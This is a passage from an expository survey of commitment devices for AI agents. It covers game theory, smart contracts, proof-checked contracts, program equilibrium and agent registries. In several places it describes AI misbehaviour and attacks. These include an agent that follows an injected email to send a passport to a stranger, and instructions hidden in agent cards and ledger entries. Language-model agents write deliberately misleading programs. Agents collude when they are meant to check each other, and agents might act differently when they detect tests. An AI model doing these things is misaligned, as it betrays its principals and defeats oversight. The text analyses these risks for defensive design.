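These devices are hard to build because there are infinitely many of them, and each must specify a response to all the others. Gudmundsson and Hougaard use simpler ones, called reaction functions, that respond only to the other agent's action. In the data trade there are four: always perform, always cheat, do the same as the other agent, and do the opposite. An outcome can occur only if it is consistent with both agents' reaction functions.

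If both agents choose "do the same", their rules are consistent with both performing or both cheating. The model assumes that they get the better outcome, in which both perform. If the seller switched to "always cheat", both would cheat, and the seller would get 1 instead of 3. Neither agent therefore gains by changing its rule. The rule is also safe, because an agent that copies the other's action never gets less than 1. Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove that a two-player outcome can be an equilibrium exactly when each player gets at least its secure payoff.

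The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not that agents will reach it. Mutual cheating also meets the condition, so a real contract would need an explicit instruction to choose the better of two consistent outcomes. With four or more players, every outcome of the game is an equilibrium for some set of rules, even one that is bad for everyone.

The idea suits joint investments best, because the action is a payment, which the contract can make itself. Suppose three agents fund a shared dataset, and each commits to pay the average of what the other two pay, rounded down. All three paying the maximum is consistent with these commitments. If one instead commits to pay nothing, the remaining two must each pay half of what the other pays, rounded down. This is possible only if both pay nothing, so the dataset gets no funding and the free rider gains nothing. In the data trade, the contract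 can make the buyer's payment but can't ensure that the seller's data is good, so the agents still need a deposit and an oracle.

### When the other side cannot quite see the commitment

Schelling's second condition is surprisingly strict. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that if the second player observes the first player's move with even slight noise, the whole benefit of committing first can disappear. The payoffs below come from Huck and Müller's experiment, which uses a game much like Bagwell's in which two firms choose how much to produce. The leader's payoff is listed first.

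| | Follower produces little | Follower produces a medium amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a lot | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader produces a medium amount | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader produces a lot, the follower's best reply is to produce little, and the leader gets 4.80. If neither sees the other's choice, both produce a medium amount and the leader gets 3.20.

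Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's output that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will produce a lot, it will treat a report of "medium" as an error and still produce little. The leader can then get 6.40 by switching to a medium amount. So the follower's certainty cannot be justified, and in the only equilibrium without randomising, both produce a medium amount.

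Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on ruling out random choices. The game also has an equilibrium in which the leader produces a lot 99 per cent of the time. A follower that receives the report "medium" then thinks it equally likely that the report is wrong or that the leader chose medium, so it is willing to vary its response. After that report it produces little 49 per cent of the time, which is just enough to stop the leader from gaining by switching. The leader gets about 4.78, almost as much as with perfect observation. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that in nearly all games with any number of players, at least one outcome of the noise-free game survives small noise in this way.

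Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on students, with 20 leaders in each version. When 1 per cent of reports were wrong, 13 leaders chose to produce a lot in the first round and 19 in the fifth. When 10 per cent were wrong, the number rose from 7 to 14. So the players moved towards van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium as they gained experience. The evidence for other learners is less clear. Schlag (2001) examined a wide range of learning processes and found that almost all of them allow the outcome in which the leader has no advantage.

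According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, commitment loses its value if observing it takes even a little effort, just as it does when observation is noisy. This is a practical problem for smart contracts, which take effort to read. A buyer that is certain the seller has lodged a proper deposit won't check the code, so the seller can avoid putting its deposit at risk by posting a similar contract with a hidden withdrawal clause. The same study finds that commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes. Agents can also avoid the problem by using one contract that starts only when it holds both deposits. They then don't need to check each other's deposits, although each must still check the contract's code.

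### Attacks by whoever commits first

The ability to commit can also make one side worse off. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, treat a smart contract as a cut in the tree of possible moves, in which its owner removes some of its own later options before play begins. This makes otherwise empty threats believable. For example, a player that would never blow up both sides over a coin can deploy a contract that will do so unless it receives the coin. The other player sees the contract and hands the coin over.

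If both players can deploy contracts, the first contract can depend on the terms of the second. Committing first never hurts a player, who can deploy an empty contract, and it often helps a lot. In the data trade, suppose the contracts can control both moves, and the seller deploys this rule first: "I perform if the buyer commits to perform and to pay me an extra 1.9. Otherwise I cheat." The buyer gets 1.1 by agreeing and 1 by refusing, so it agrees, and the seller gets 4.9. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* reports that learning agents have converged on similarly one-sided contracts, which leave the other party almost none of the gain from cooperating.

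Even a contract designed to protect both sides can be open to this attack. In one escrow design that Landis and Schwartzbach study, the seller publishes the hash of a digital item and both sides pay a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract hashes the delivered item and compares the result with the published hash. A buyer seems to have no reason to dispute a correct delivery, because it would lose its deposit.

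Let the item be worth 100 to the buyer, the price 60 and the deposit 20. The seller commits first to sending the wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing a correct one. The buyer now has two options:

- If it refuses, it gets its money back and no item, for a gain of 0.
- If it complies, it gets the item but loses the price and the deposit, for a gain of 20.

The buyer complies, although an honest trade would have given it 40. The seller gets the same amount as in an honest trade, so Landis and Schwartzbach have to assume that the seller prefers to hurt the buyer when it loses nothing by doing so. A competitor of the buyer might well have that preference.

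The escrow with an oracle resists the attack. Because the oracle sometimes errs, a false dispute could cost the seller money, so the seller no longer wants to force one. The threat also stops working on the buyer. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that the outcome is the same whichever agent commits first. A program can quickly check whether a contract has this property when there are two agents and both see every move, but the general problem is PSPACE-hard.

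On a blockchain, the miner or validator who assembles the next block decides the order of commitments. It sees the waiting transactions, can simulate their effects, and can insert its own immediately before them ("front-running") or after them ("back-running"). *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* calls the resulting profit maximal extractable value. For example, if a buyer's agent offers up to 50 for a licence on sale at 40, the block's producer can buy it first and resell it to the agent at 50. Similarly, if the bids are 80 and 50 in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a seller that sees them can raise the price from 50 to 79 by adding a false bid of 79.

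When agents race to commit first, the block's producer could put its own commitment first or sell the first place. Agents can use cryptographic commitments to hide the contents of their transactions until the order is fixed, so others can't react to them. But the producer can still leave a transaction out, and an attacker can try to cut a rival off from the network until the attacker's own commitment is in place. The final order of commitments can therefore be unfair even if the ledger makes it common knowledge.

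### Contracts that require a proof before each action

A deposit makes cheating expensive but doesn't prevent it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes blocking forbidden actions instead. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds whatever the contract protects, such as money or documents, and is the agent's only channel to the outside. For each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

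In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract sets a budget of 2,000 euros including fees, allows the passport to go only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to have a rating of at least 7 out of 10. An AI model with a prompt that both sides fixed in advance gives the ratings. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee. The agency's agent then tries the following:

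1. It tries to book the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The Airlock refuses because the hotel has no rating.
2. It asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same recorded answer.
3. It finds the Aurora, which gets an 8, and books it for 900 euros.
4. It reads an email telling it to send the passport to a stranger's address, and tries to do so. The Airlock refuses.
5. It claims its fee before the visa has arrived, and the Airlock refuses again.
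6. It sends the passport to the consulate, the visa is granted, and the Airlock releases the fee without asking the family.

The Airlock enforces the contract by checking only whether each action complies with it. It does not detect the agent's self-interest or the malicious email, so it provides no information about intention.

The agent often cannot see everything that matters, and its proof has to allow for this. Let *v* be what the agent sees, let C(*s*) mean that state *s* keeps to the contract, and let D(*s*, *s*′) mean that an action begun in *s* might pass through *s*′. Leaving aside changes while the proof is being prepared, the agent must prove that

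$$\forall s\,\forall s'\;\bigl(\mathrm{View}(s)=v \,\wedge\, C(s) \,\wedge\, D(s,s')\bigr) \Rightarrow C(s')$$

This has the same form as the possible-worlds definition of knowledge. Assuming that the contract has held so far, the agent must show that the action is safe in every state it cannot distinguish from the actual one. Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros and the next hotel may add a fee of up to 50 that the agent cannot see. The agent can prove that a booking of 1,050 euros is safe, but it cannot prove this for a booking of 1,060, even if the hotel would have charged no fee. The agent must also prove that the description D covers the action, because an action that D does not cover would otherwise pass automatically.

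Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the protections hold at every moment from the contract's start to its close, whatever the agent does, even if it is malicious. The agency gets its fee only if the bookings and visa are in place, and if the job is unfinished, the Airlock starts the refund by the deadline. They do not prove that the agent will finish the job. The guarantee rests on seven assumptions, none of which requires the agent to be honest:

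| Assumption | How it could fail in the travel example |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| The descriptions of the tools cover everything the tools can do | A hotel adds a fee that the description leaves out |
| The Airlock starts the contract correctly and keeps it within the rules between actions | It waits too long to begin the refund |
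| The Airlock runs as specified | The machine's owner tampers with it |
| The Airlock's records match the world | A hotel cancels, but the record still shows a room |
| The clauses express the protection the parties want | The hotel and the flight are for different dates |
| The agent has no other way to act | The agent can reach the internet directly |

The fourth assumption relies on attestation, so the physical attacks on secure chips apply here too. The sixth is the hardest to check because the parties have to notice what they forgot to ask for. A hotel could also write its description to win a high rating from the AI model, and every proof that used the rating would still be valid. In the data trade, a clause requiring "useful data" would need a similar AI model to judge the data.

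Unlike a smart contract, the Airlock can control bank payments, bookings and documents as well as assets on a ledger. Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their theorems in Lean, a program for verifying proofs, but have not measured how often agents find the proofs in time or what resources this takes. They also note that enforceable agreements could make threats and harmful collusion easier to sustain.

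### Contracts between language models

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested whether contracts help language models cooperate. In their benchmark, CT-Bench, two players cross a board of red and blue squares and pay a chip of the matching colour for each step. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also gets two green chips for the start and goal squares. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't gets nothing. Both players can reach the goal without help on 20 of the 80 boards, only one can on 40, and neither can on the other 20.

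Six models each played against a copy of themselves. Without a contract, a player could promise to pay chips for some of its partner's later steps, but nothing enforced the promise. On average the models broke 32 per cent of these promises, with rates ranging from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B. Some of these failures were not deliberate, because the player had run out of the right chips.

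Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. In the coded version, a judge model turned their agreement into a list of squares and payers, both players approved it, and the game moved the chips automatically. A player that could not pay scored 0. In the natural-language version, the judge reread the whole negotiation at each turn and decided whether it covered the move.

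With coded contracts, the players' combined score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. The difference between the two kinds of contract was clearest on the boards where each player needed the other:

| Arrangement | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|
| Promises only | 61 per cent |
| Coded contract | 79 per cent |
| Natural-language contract | 46 per cent |

The game enforced both kinds of contract, so enforcement alone cannot explain why one helped and the other hurt. Coverage doesn't explain it either, because under both kinds each player promised to pay for about 1.3 of its partner's squares on average. The partner needed 2, so most pairs had to make further deals during play. They proposed 3.0 such deals per game with coded contracts, but only 1.4 with natural-language contracts. When the models turned down a deal, they cited the existing contract 94 per cent of the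 time under natural language and 74 per cent under code. They seem to have treated an incomplete contract as complete, and the list of squares in a coded contract may have made the gaps easier to see.

On boards where one player could finish alone, coded contracts also raised the weaker player's score by 68 per cent, without significantly changing the stronger player's. The more capable models of late 2026 might bargain harder, since in theory the player with the better alternative to a deal can take most of the gain.

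The six models all date from 2025, and several were small even then. Five played each board only once under each arrangement, while GPT-4.1 played each board five times. Each model played only with a copy of itself, so the results do not show what happens when a model that keeps 99 per cent of its promises deals with one that keeps 6 per cent.

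## Agents that publish their code or strategy

Two agents can make their moves depend on each other without a deposit or a judge if each leaves its decision to a program that the other's program can read. Tennenholtz named the theory of such games "program equilibrium" in 2004. In the data trade, the buyer and the seller would each submit a program that takes the other's source code as input and outputs "perform" or "cheat". *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) adds that each program can also read its own code, and that a program that never finishes gets a default move, such as cheating. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither agent could gain by changing only its own program.

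### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Howard and McAfee each described a program in the 1980s that performs if the other program's text is identical to its own and cheats otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. If both agents submit CliqueBot, both perform and get 3. If the seller submits anything else, the buyer's CliqueBot cheats, so the seller gets at most 1. Neither agent gains by switching, so the two CliqueBots are an equilibrium. Two programs that always cheat are also an equilibrium. According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), program equilibria can produce any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself, much like the conditional devices of Kalai and colleagues.

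Suppose the seller adds the comment "version 2" to its copy. A comment has no effect on what a program does, but the two texts now differ, so both programs cheat and each agent gets 1. Renaming a variable would have the same result. The agents could add a list of other acceptable programs, but as Barasz and colleagues point out, someone has to decide in advance which programs to include.

### Cooperating on a proof

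Barasz and colleagues propose a more flexible program called FairBot. It performs if it can prove that the other program will perform against it, and otherwise cheats. As long as its logical system proves only true statements, FairBot never performs against a program that cheats against it.

When two FairBots meet, each performs if it can prove that the other will, and cheats otherwise, so mutual performance and mutual cheating both look consistent. Löb's theorem implies that both perform. By the theorem, a system that can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" can also prove φ itself. Even a reliable system can therefore prove that sentence only for statements it can prove anyway. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that when φ is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

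Let A be "the buyer's FairBot performs", B be "the seller's FairBot performs", and □ mean "there is a proof that". The argument then runs:

1. By the programs' code, □B → A and □A → B.
2. If there is a proof of "A and B", there is a proof of each. Both programs then find the proof they are looking for, and both perform. So □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
3. The system can prove step 2 from the code alone.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove A ∧ B. Both searches succeed, and both programs perform.

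The argument depends only on what the programs do, so changing a comment in the code makes no difference. A real program has to limit its search to proofs up to some length *k*. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that two FairBots still perform if *k* is large enough. If *k* is too small for either to find a proof, both cheat.

A program that sounds more trusting can do worse. CupodBot performs unless it can prove that the other program will cheat. By the same argument with the two moves exchanged, two CupodBots prove that they will both cheat, and do so. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot. In the paper's logical system, exchanging "perform" and "cheat" turns any proof into another of the same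 length. FairBot therefore finds a proof that CupodBot performs exactly when CupodBot finds a proof that FairBot cheats. If both found their proofs, FairBot would perform although the system had proved that it cheats. So neither finds one, FairBot cheats, and CupodBot performs and gets 0.

FairBot performs against a program that always performs, so it gets 3 when it could have got 5 by cheating. Barasz and colleagues also describe PrudentBot, which performs only if it has both the proof FairBot requires and a proof that the other program would cheat against one that always cheats. PrudentBot cheats against a program that always performs, but cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

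### Simulation and similarity

A program could also run the other program to find out what it does. If both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a version that stops. With a small probability ε, the program performs without simulating, and otherwise it simulates the other program and copies the result. When two of these meet, some simulation in the chain eventually performs without simulating further, and every program above it copies that move, so both perform. With ε = 0.05, the chain has 20 programs on average. Against this program, a seller that always cheats gets 5 one time in 20 and 1 otherwise, or 1.2 on average, so it does better by performing.

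With three agents, each program simulates two others, so each simulation starts almost two more on average, and the number of simulations can grow without end. The programs avoid this if they share their random numbers, because they then all stop at the same level.

All of these methods require access to the other program. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and colleagues instead give each program a single number that measures how different the two programs are. The number depends on which programs the agents submit, so a seller that switches to a cheating program changes the number the buyer's program receives, and can end up worse off as a result.

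In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a similarity score before a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. Six never cooperated at a score of 0 per cent and always did at 100 per cent, completing the switch somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated at any score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 per cent, its highest rate, but never at 100 per cent.

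Here the score was fixed before the model chose, so cheating could not change it. A selfish agent then has reason to cooperate only if it treats its own choice as evidence of the other agent's. In the data trade, suppose the seller thinks that if it cheats, the buyer will also cheat with probability *b* and otherwise perform. Cheating is then worth *b* + 5(1 − *b*), which is less than 3 when *b* is above one half. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because the seller's choice does not cause the buyer's.

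The models were also bad at judging whether a score meant anything. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated when the score was high, even after Kundu and colleagues told them it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. An agent could therefore exploit such models by getting them to accept a meaningless score.

A small increase in what programs know about each other can move them from mutual cheating to full cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, each of which received a signal with partial information about which program it faced. In one setting, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80 per cent confident of facing one they would cooperate with. When the signal removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the other program, every equilibrium was mutual cheating. At 48 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every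 simulated population reached it. Duclaux and colleagues regard this as a danger where AI agents are supposed to check each other's work, because cooperation between them would be collusion.

### Language models that write and read programs

In a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's source code, the top three programs ignored it and played randomly. Language models are better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when comments and revealing class names were removed, and 84 per cent when every name was a random string. Models did worse on programs that used randomness.

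They then had pairs of agents running on the model Kimi K2 write Python programs that played each other. Each pair went through ten rounds of writing, and each program played ten turns of either the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as the data trade, or a game of collecting coins on a grid. Before writing, an agent could read the other's previous program, and during play each program received the other's current code. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to consider deception.

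Another model, GPT-4o, judged that only the agents told to consider deception wrote a significant number of programs designed mainly to mislead. These agents did not score much higher than their opponents. GPT-4o also read each agent's private plan, so its verdicts do not show that an opponent who saw only the code would have noticed the deception. Programs examined their opponent's code most in the first round and relied more on the history of play later.

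In one coin game, an agent planned to predict its opponent's next move while making its program look like a simple rule that heads for the nearest coin. It planned to use a decoy function and misleading comments. The finished program had neither, but bland names such as "score_after" obscured the prediction. The published code contained everything needed to work out the program's behaviour, but a hasty reader could have missed the prediction.

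In a separate test, pairs of agents running on DeepSeek-V3 were told to write programs, without consulting each other, that would cooperate with similar programs. Over ten runs of 20 turns, they cooperated on 85.5 per cent of moves. After a turn in which both had cooperated, both cooperated again 305 times out of 306. But the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit-for-tat, which copies the other's last move. Two such programs would cooperate without reading each other's code, so the test does not show how much reading the code contributed. None of these games was a one-off trade, in which agents cannot rely on later turns to punish cheating.

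### Strategies in prose

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses short texts as strategies instead of code. One player alone decides whether to share 60 units equally or take them all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' texts and applies the decider's. Nine strategies each played against every strategy, including themselves, in both roles. The model chose to share in 55 of the 81 decisions, or 68 per cent.

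The highest-scoring text was "I will treat you as you would treat me", followed by an instruction to share if and only if the other would share. "I always TAKE" scored lowest and "I always SHARE" second lowest. Two strategies that both reward cooperation took from each other. One refuses to share with anyone who is generous to takers, and the other with anyone who would take from the generous. Each applied its rule correctly, so reading the other's text more carefully would not have helped.

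Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, matched the original decisions in 79 and 78 of 81 cases, so current models interpreted the texts fairly consistently. The experiment could not measure deception about what a player would do, because the published text determined the decision. The sharing rate also depends on the choice of the nine texts, two of which ignored the other player.

When two players each share if and only if the other would, the texts of their strategies are equally consistent with sharing and taking. The model chose sharing, partly because it associated the text with tit-for-tat. Glass points out that the reader made this choice and neither strategy determined it. With two FairBots, no reader has to choose, because Löb's theorem implies that they cooperate.

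### What the agents must have in common

Program equilibrium assumes it is common knowledge that each published program is the one that runs, that both sides read it the same way, and that neither side can change its program after the other's program has read it.

Suppose the seller publishes FairBot but runs a program that always cheats. The buyer's FairBot proves that the published program performs, so it performs and gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, the only pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the data trade, that means both players cheat. Attestation can link the running program to the published one, but the buyer has to know that the two are linked. If the seller is running FairBot but the buyer suspects a swap, the buyer will submit a program that cheats,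 and FairBot will cheat too.

Even ordinary code can be read in two ways. Suppose the seller's program performs if the buyer's deposit is at least 5/2, which is 2.5 in Python 3 but is rounded down to 2 in Python 2. If the deposit is 2.2, a buyer who reads the program as Python 2 expects the seller to perform, but a seller running Python 3 cheats. Publishing a strategy in prose is riskier, because if both agents publish "I perform if and only if you would", the buyer's model may settle on performing and the seller's on cheating. The two agents do not need identical methods, however. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots with different logical systems still cooperate if both systems can prove everything in some shared system that is strong enough for the argument.

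Timing matters because a program bases its decision on text that could change after the program reads it. Suppose both agents publish CliqueBot at noon, and the buyer's copy compares the texts at 12:01 and sends the payment. If the seller can replace its program at 12:02, it can cheat and get 5. A replacement before the comparison would have been harmless, because the buyer's program would have read the new text. The agents could prevent late changes by storing both programs in a smart contract that nobody can alter.

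An agent can choose some programs without all the levels of common knowledge. If the text that FairBot reads is the program that runs, FairBot gets at least 1 whatever the other agent submits, so its owner can use it without knowing what the other agent knows. CliqueBot is equally safe, but it achieves cooperation only if both agents expect exactly the same text.

### Why a shared text can leave the outcome unknown

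Agents may have common knowledge of two short programs and still not know what the programs will do. Duclaux and colleagues give an example that fits the data trade. The buyer submits FairBot, and the seller submits this program: "If I can prove that the other program is CupodBot, cheat. Otherwise, perform." Both programs search only proofs of *k* symbols. FairBot is not CupodBot, so the seller's search fails and the seller performs. But FairBot performs only if it can prove that the seller will perform, and that proof has to show, within *k* symbols, that a search through all proofs of *k* symbols fails.

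When a program's search for a proof fails, a proof of that failure does not always fit within the same search limit. Consider a program that, when it meets itself, performs only if it finds a proof within the limit that it will cheat, and otherwise cheats. It cannot find such a proof, because it would then perform and the proof would be false. So the search fails and the program cheats. If a proof of this failure fit within the limit, it would also show that the program cheats, so the search would have found it and would not have failed.

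In the trade, nobody knows whether the proof fits within *k* symbols. If it does, the logical system can prove in about *n* symbols that it has no contradiction of up to about *n* symbols, and whether it can is an open problem. The agents get 3 each if the proof fits, and otherwise the buyer gets 5 and the seller 0. They could find out by running the programs, but that means trying every proof of up to *k* symbols, which is impractical. As with factoring, the agents know the answer only in the possible-worlds sense.

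Rice's theorem implies that no method can correctly decide a question about behaviour for every possible program. Agents can still understand some particular programs, and an agent that wants others to trust its program can write one that is easy to analyse.

Neither CliqueBot nor FairBot suits agents made of trained weights. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes weights as unstructured and not unique, because different sets of numbers can produce the same behaviour. Swapping two units in a network, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the outputs, so a CliqueBot that compared weights would reject a network that behaves identically. FairBot would also have no short code from which to start a proof.

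Simulation still works in principle, because it requires only running the other agent. But the seller would have to let the buyer's program run its weights, and one run shows only one of the answers a partly random model might give. The seller's model might also behave differently if it can tell a simulation from the real trade. Duclaux and colleagues make the same point about testing, which deters cheating only if an agent cannot tell tests from real use.

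Lin and colleagues propose that agents act through readable source code, which language models write and interpret. In the data trade, the seller's model could write a ten-line program that determines whether the data is delivered. The buyer would then have to understand ten lines instead of billions of weights, but would learn little about how the model behaves outside this trade. The buyer could also misread the program. If each agent reads a program correctly 88 per cent of the time, as o4-mini did, and their errors are independent, both are right only 77 per cent of the time.

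## How AI agents use and read public records

Publishing a promise or a program helps only if other agents can find it, read it and tell who published it. By late 2026, developers had deployed three kinds of records for this purpose: registries of agents on blockchains, signed descriptions of agents on the web, and signed permissions to pay.

### What each record asserts

ERC-8004, a standard for agent registries, has run on Ethereum since January 29, 2026. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it so that agents from different organisations could find and choose each other without prior trust. It defines registries for identities, ratings and independent checks of an agent's work, called validations. Agents use the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol to pass tasks to each other, and each agent describes itself in a file called an agent card. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced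 in September 2025, uses signed permissions called mandates.

| Record | What it asserts | Who stands behind it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity entry | This address owns agent number N, whose description is at this location | The entry's owner | Whether the agent exists and does what the description claims |
| Rating | This address gave the agent this number under this label | Whoever controls the address | Whether the reviewer ever dealt with the agent |
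| Validation | This validator gave this piece of work a score from 0 to 100 | A validator that the agent's owner chose | Whether the validator is competent and independent |
| Signed agent card | This key signed this list of skills and contact details | The key's holder | Who the holder is, and which model the agent runs on |
| Payment mandate | The user approved this purchase, or any purchase within these limits | The user, and also the agent's key if the user is absent | Whether the user understood the terms, and whether the goods will arrive |

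In Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard, an agent's identity entry is a token that its owner can sell. The ratings stay attached to the token, so a dishonest buyer can acquire an honest seller's history. A revised text of the standard states that the registry cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. That text also required reviewers to have the agent's signed permission. The deployed contract dropped this rule and rejects only ratings from the agent's own owner and operators, who can evade the ban by creating a new address.

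### Empty entries and cheap ratings

*Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated) reports 530,266 agent registrations on 16 blockchains up to September 1, 2026. Most of these probably don't represent working agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to May 13. Only 3 per cent of those on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service. Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry operating on these blockchains.

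The ratings are even less informative:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings that cite no payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those reviewers' ratings are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose addresses received their first funds from a common source. A common source doesn't prove that the addresses have a single owner, since strangers can fund theirs from the same exchange. But the ratings are unreliable even without such proof, because a single rating can change an agent's average so much. One top rating lifts the median agent's average above 90 out of 100. The contract also accepts numbers far outside that range, so one rating of about −155,000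 would cut the average of the most-rated agent, which has 1,552 ratings, from 99.9 to 0.

The prospect of losing later trades won't deter a seller from sending junk if it can restore its rating for a few cents. *AgentValve* (2026) adds that a rating does not limit how much a buyer can lose by relying on it, whereas a deposit at least has a known size.

Shen and colleagues found 505,567 ratings by September, from only 21,872 addresses. One address had written every rating on the Gnosis blockchain. A buyer that checks only an agent's average score would not notice this.

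### Signed cards and payment mandates

More than 150 organisations supported A2A within a year, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*. Version 1.0 of the protocol specifies how to sign an agent card. The signer first converts the card to a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same characters, and then signs the result. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes two attacks on cards. An attacker can copy a trusted card and change only the address to which other agents send requests. An attacker can also hide instructions in a card's list of skills, so that they reach the model of an agent that reads the card.

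A signature stops the first attack if the reader already knows which key to expect, but not the second, because the attacker can sign its own card. Readers also may not check signatures at all. In AG2, a toolkit for building agents, signing and checking are both optional, according to its *Card Signing*.

A developer objected in the public discussion of *ERC-8004* that neither that standard nor A2A includes the agent's language model in what the agent signs. An agent can therefore switch to a cheaper model and keep its identity. Zhou (2026) makes a similar complaint about tools in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*. An agent certified to write code can later acquire a web browser, and its certificate stays valid. Zhou proposes putting a hash of the agent's set of tools into the certificate, so that any change makes verification fail.

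Mandates are private records that the parties to a purchase show each other. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant signs the details of the purchase. The user then approves them on a screen that no language model controls and signs one mandate for the merchant and another for the companies that move the money. If the user will be away, they instead sign limits, such as two concert tickets for at most $1,000, together with the agent's public key. The agent later signs a specific purchase, and the merchant checks it against the limits.

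AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* calls this principle "Verifiable Intent". A mandate proves only that the user's key approved the terms. The user may have misread them, or may no longer want the tickets when the agent buys them.

Most public data on payments by agents come from a different protocol, x402, which lets a program pay for a web request. Shen and colleagues found 432,913 payments worth $130,171 through one x402 contract on Base. The median payment was about an eighth of a cent. The number of payments per month fell from 240,098 in March 2026 to 1,098 in August. Most of the total value came from one day in December 2025, when a chain of addresses passed the same money from one to the next.

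### Checking a ledger through a tool

An AI agent reads a ledger by calling a tool that queries a data provider. The agent's language model then receives text such as "Deposit: 3, locked". The provider could send a false answer, an attacker could alter the answer in transit, or the agent's operator could replace it. The model could therefore receive the same text even if there were no deposit, so by the possible-worlds definition it does not know that the deposit is there.

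Whoever writes a ledger entry can also plant instructions in it for the model, as the EchoLeak attack did in an email.

To check the seller's deposit and promise properly, the buyer's software would have to do the following:

1. **Start from a block it already trusts.** The software needs a known block hash, and on a ledger that works by voting it also needs the list of validators. Whoever supplies these can supply an entire false ledger. An old list is risky too, because validators that have since left lose little by signing a false history.
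2. **Check the block headers.** A header is a short summary that contains the previous block's hash and a root hash of the block's contents. The software checks that the headers link up. It then checks that miners did the required work, or that more than two thirds of the validators signed.
3. **Check the entry.** A short list of hashes connects the entry to the root in the header, as in Certificate Transparency. The software should check the contract's current balance as well as the original payment, since the seller may have withdrawn the deposit.
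4. **Check the depth.** Enough later blocks must follow the entry, or the validators must have made it final.
5. **Check the signature on the promise.** The software also needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to this seller, which a registry entry alone does not give.
6. **Check that the newest block is recent.** Otherwise a provider could show the buyer a genuine ledger that stops yesterday, before the seller withdrew its deposit.

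The last check needs a trusted clock because the buyer must compare the time in each header with the current time, and a language model learns the date only from text that somebody gives it. A clock also helps the buyer detect false blocks, because an attacker with 10 per cent of Bitcoin's computing power would take about ten hours to mine six blocks, which normally take one hour.

The buyer can get some protection without a clock by posting a random number to the ledger. A block that contains the number must have been created after the buyer chose it, so if the deposit is still there in that block, the seller had not withdrawn it when the buyer chose the number. The seller could still withdraw it in the next block, unless the contract locks it.

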